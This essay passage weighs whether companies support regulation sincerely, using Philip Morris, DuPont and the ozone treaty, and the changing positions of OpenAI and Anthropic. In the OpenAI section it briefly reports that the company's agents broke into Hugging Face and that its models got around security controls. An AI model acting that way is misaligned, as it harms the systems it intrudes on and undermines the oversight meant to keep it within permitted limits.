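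Critics could see much of this without the secret files. In June 2001 four health organizations pointed out that the Davis bill would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable. Companies could have used that clause to resist almost any change that led people to smoke less. Philip Morris had openly asked for such a limit.

The internal papers do show that the policy was deliberate. In a confidential 1998 paper, which Landman summarizes, the company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended regulation that would let adults keep accepting the inherent risks of smoking. He feared that the FDA's usual requirement that products be "safe and effective" could lead to a new Prohibition. About nine years later, *Developing Regulatory Strategies*, an internal Philip Morris International guide, told managers to pursue both public health and business goals, and ruled out support for any regulation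 that deprived adults of the ability to buy tobacco.

This case also shows a weakness in the amendment test. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a broader bill that several health groups supported. McDaniel and Malone suspect the company knew the bill would fail, so endorsing it would have carried little risk. But the company also endorsed the law Congress passed in 2009, which repealed part of the preemption Scruggs had sworn to defend. His threat may have been a bargaining position, or the company may have decided that regulation was worth more than the clause. It is unclear which, because McDaniel and Malone found only 115 company documents from 2003 and none from 2004.

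One company's files can't show how reliable the tests are in general. The tobacco papers became public because states sued the industry over the harm it did, so they are more likely to reveal strategic behavior than a randomly chosen company's papers would be. No comparable archive exists for a company that supported a rule sincerely.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The chemical company DuPont had a profit motive for supporting a rule that did a great deal of good. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile lobbied against restrictions. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997)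 traces how DuPont's position changed.

British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986 two DuPont scientists concluded that the growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000.

DuPont also had a commercial reason to change. Its main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. It expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of an earlier American ban on CFCs in spray cans, so DuPont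 also wanted an international rule.

The circumstances test doesn't clearly show whether DuPont's support was sincere, since the science and the company's interests both gave it reason to support regulation in 1986. Low profits alone don't explain the timing, because they had lasted for years. The ozone hole explains it better, but it could have persuaded DuPont's managers either that CFCs were dangerous or that strict American rules were coming.

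In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely, although the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. A company official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. But DuPont's head of external affairs had argued that competitors would announce first if DuPont waited, and he wanted the company to get most of the credit. DuPont also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, so although it passed the test of acting alone, doing so cost it little.

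In 1990 Congress unintentionally created something close to an amendment test. It taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce, and it limited some of DuPont's substitutes, which also damaged ozone. DuPont argued against these limits, then accepted some of them. In 1991 it urged the government to phase out CFCs faster. The tax had removed part of DuPont's gain, which makes this support look sincere, but DuPont had by then committed itself to the substitutes, and a faster phase-out would help sell them.

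DuPont describes its role as seeking scientific understanding and developing alternatives. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance one of "the green and the greedy". Both descriptions fit the facts. The important difference from Philip Morris is that, once the rule was in force, DuPont would profit by replacing a harmful product, while Philip Morris would profit by continuing to sell one.

AI developers fall between Philip Morris and DuPont. Like Philip Morris, they would go on selling the product that the law regulates. But a developer that was unusually good at making models safe could gain from a strict standard, as DuPont gained from its substitutes.

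### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI's position on whether developers should need approval before they release a model has moved with the political climate.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Congress should license the most powerful models | Senators of both parties wanted new rules |
| May 2025 | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | The Trump administration was removing AI rules |
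| June 2026 | Congress should fund tests but not require approval | The president had just asked for voluntary testing |
| September 2026 | Developers should have to pass alignment evaluations before deployment | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and states were passing laws |

*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces the 2025 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman reversed himself on licensing. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. The question was loaded, but Altman could have opposed such a process for ordinary models while still supporting licenses for the most dangerous ones. He did not make that distinction, and said he preferred that the industry develop its own standards, which a government body might then adopt.

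Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. But he said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". That may be true, but he gave no example of what he had learned. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford guesses that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a different mood in Washington. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also warned against pre-approval at the hearing, although he had welcomed a licensing framework in 2023. Because both companies shifted in the same direction after an election, the election is a likely cause.

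Altman's reversal on licensing is poor evidence of sincerity, but it also doesn't fit the theory that he wanted a license in 2023 to hold back competitors. He told the senators that American developers were ahead of China's by "not a huge amount of time", so if that had been his motive, he had at least as much reason to want a license in 2025.

In June 2026 Altman was still lobbying against required government approval. He instead asked for more money and more scientists for the Commerce Department's tests, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three months later OpenAI asked for mandatory evaluation "gates" before deployment. The two positions are compatible if a developer could pass the gates without the government's permission. In that case, OpenAI still opposes required government approval, which was the central part of what Altman requested in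 2023.

One item on OpenAI's September list would have required developers to give prompt written notice whenever a model got around security controls. This would have been uncomfortable for OpenAI, whose own models had recently done so. A company that only wanted to burden others would be unlikely to have chosen this rule.

The Philip Morris case suggests another explanation, that a company in trouble can improve its reputation by asking for regulation. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its reputation was especially valuable. OpenAI also urged Congress to act before it adjourned. By November 1, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expected AI companies to face a harsher Washington after the midterm elections. In 2001, Philip Morris had also calculated that it was better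 to seek regulation while Congress was friendly. But a company worried about its models would also have wanted Congress to hurry.

OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois is better evidence of sincerity, because it won over a critic who had little reason to flatter the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, was "pleasantly surprised" by it, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Politico also describes OpenAI's campaign in the states as a backup plan, adopted after the industry's efforts in Washington stalled. OpenAI's later statements praising state laws belong to the same campaign, so an observer should not count each as a new sign of sincerity.

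*Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) describes Altman's promise to slow down without waiting for Congress. The promise named no speed or date, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI has kept it, and a company whose support was only strategic could have made it just as easily as a sincere one.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has been more consistent than OpenAI, but less consistent than its supporters sometimes suggest. In July 2023 Dario Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release. A year later Anthropic objected to a California bill, partly because it allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred, and in 2025 it asked only for a disclosure law. In June 2026 Amodei returned to a stricter position, asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

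Amodei attributed the last change to more capable models, including Anthropic's own Mythos, and said that serious biological risks might soon follow. A sincere company should respond to new evidence like this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Washington was not seriously considering anything so strict, so Anthropic was not just following the political mood.

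Anthropic's behavior in 2025 is the strongest evidence that its support is sincere. The new administration disliked AI regulation, and OpenAI's requests became milder. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium on state laws, and the president's AI adviser publicly attacked the company. A strategic company could have avoided the quarrel by staying quiet, particularly since SB 53 gave Anthropic almost no advantage over start-ups. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and some of them may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. If that reputation brings in enough customers, a strategic company would have accepted the quarrel too.

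Anthropic's changes to its own safety policy count somewhat against its sincerity. In September 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one without a firm promise to pause alone, arguing that the world might not be any safer if a careful developer stopped while others continued. The same month it gave its first $20 million to a group that campaigns for laws binding every developer.

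A frightened company would do this in the two-company game, but a strategic company would also drop a burdensome promise and campaign for a rule that burdened its rivals equally. The change is therefore weak evidence about motive. It is stronger evidence about how much to rely on voluntary promises, since Anthropic dropped this one after less than three years.

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. Karpf had objected that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay the sale. The sale shows that Amodei's concern has limits. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's support for regulation is sincere, because a company that thinks it must stay at the frontier to influence AI needs money as much as one that only wants profit. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 95 percent of strategic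 ones would have sold shares, someone who had put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at 60 percent would lower it only to about 59 percent.

The sale makes Anthropic's other acts harder to interpret. If a reputation for responsibility raised the offer price by just 0.1 percent, it brought in an extra $81 million. Under the signaling condition, an act before the sale would have been convincing only if it cost more than that, and publishing a safety framework costs far less.

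Limits on the pace of AI development could meet the condition. Karpf notes that Anthropic had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If such limits made investors value the company even 1 percent less, its shareholders would lose about $17.5 billion. Amodei published principles that included these limits in the same month as the share sale, and few companies acting strategically would take that risk lightly. But the loss depends on whether the limits pass and whether they also slow competitors. A better test would be whether Anthropic still supports Amodei's proposed exemption for challengers when Congress is about to vote on it.

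### Does motive matter to a rule's merit?

As with the scrubber rule, a company's motive for supporting a rule does not determine whether the rule is good. The ozone treaty would have protected people from ultraviolet radiation just as well if DuPont had cared only about money. The 2009 tobacco law also brought gains, although Philip Morris wanted it. It required large picture warnings on cigarette packs, limited marketing to young people and let the FDA reduce nicotine levels, though not to zero.

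Anyone who knew what Philip Morris wanted would have looked for clauses that protected its existing business, and the 2009 tobacco law contained several. It exempted products already on sale by February 15, 2007 from the FDA approval that many newer products needed before marketing. Yandle's list of clues includes this kind of grandfather clause. Glantz and colleagues also criticized the law for giving the industry three nonvoting seats on the committee that advises the FDA on tobacco science.

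A company's motive also helps predict what it will do after a rule passes. A strategic supporter may defend the clauses that benefit it and lobby to weaken the others, so legislators should not rely on it for honest data or help with enforcement. They can reduce that reliance by giving the regulator its own funding and experts, which would be sensible even if every company were sincere.

Sincere supporters can be wrong about a rule too. In 1970 American health advocates worked with tobacco companies to take cigarette advertising off television and radio. Broadcasters had been required to balance those advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which disappeared along with the advertisements. According to Glantz and colleagues, the messages had affected people more than the advertisements had, and the tobacco companies had wanted to get rid of the messages.
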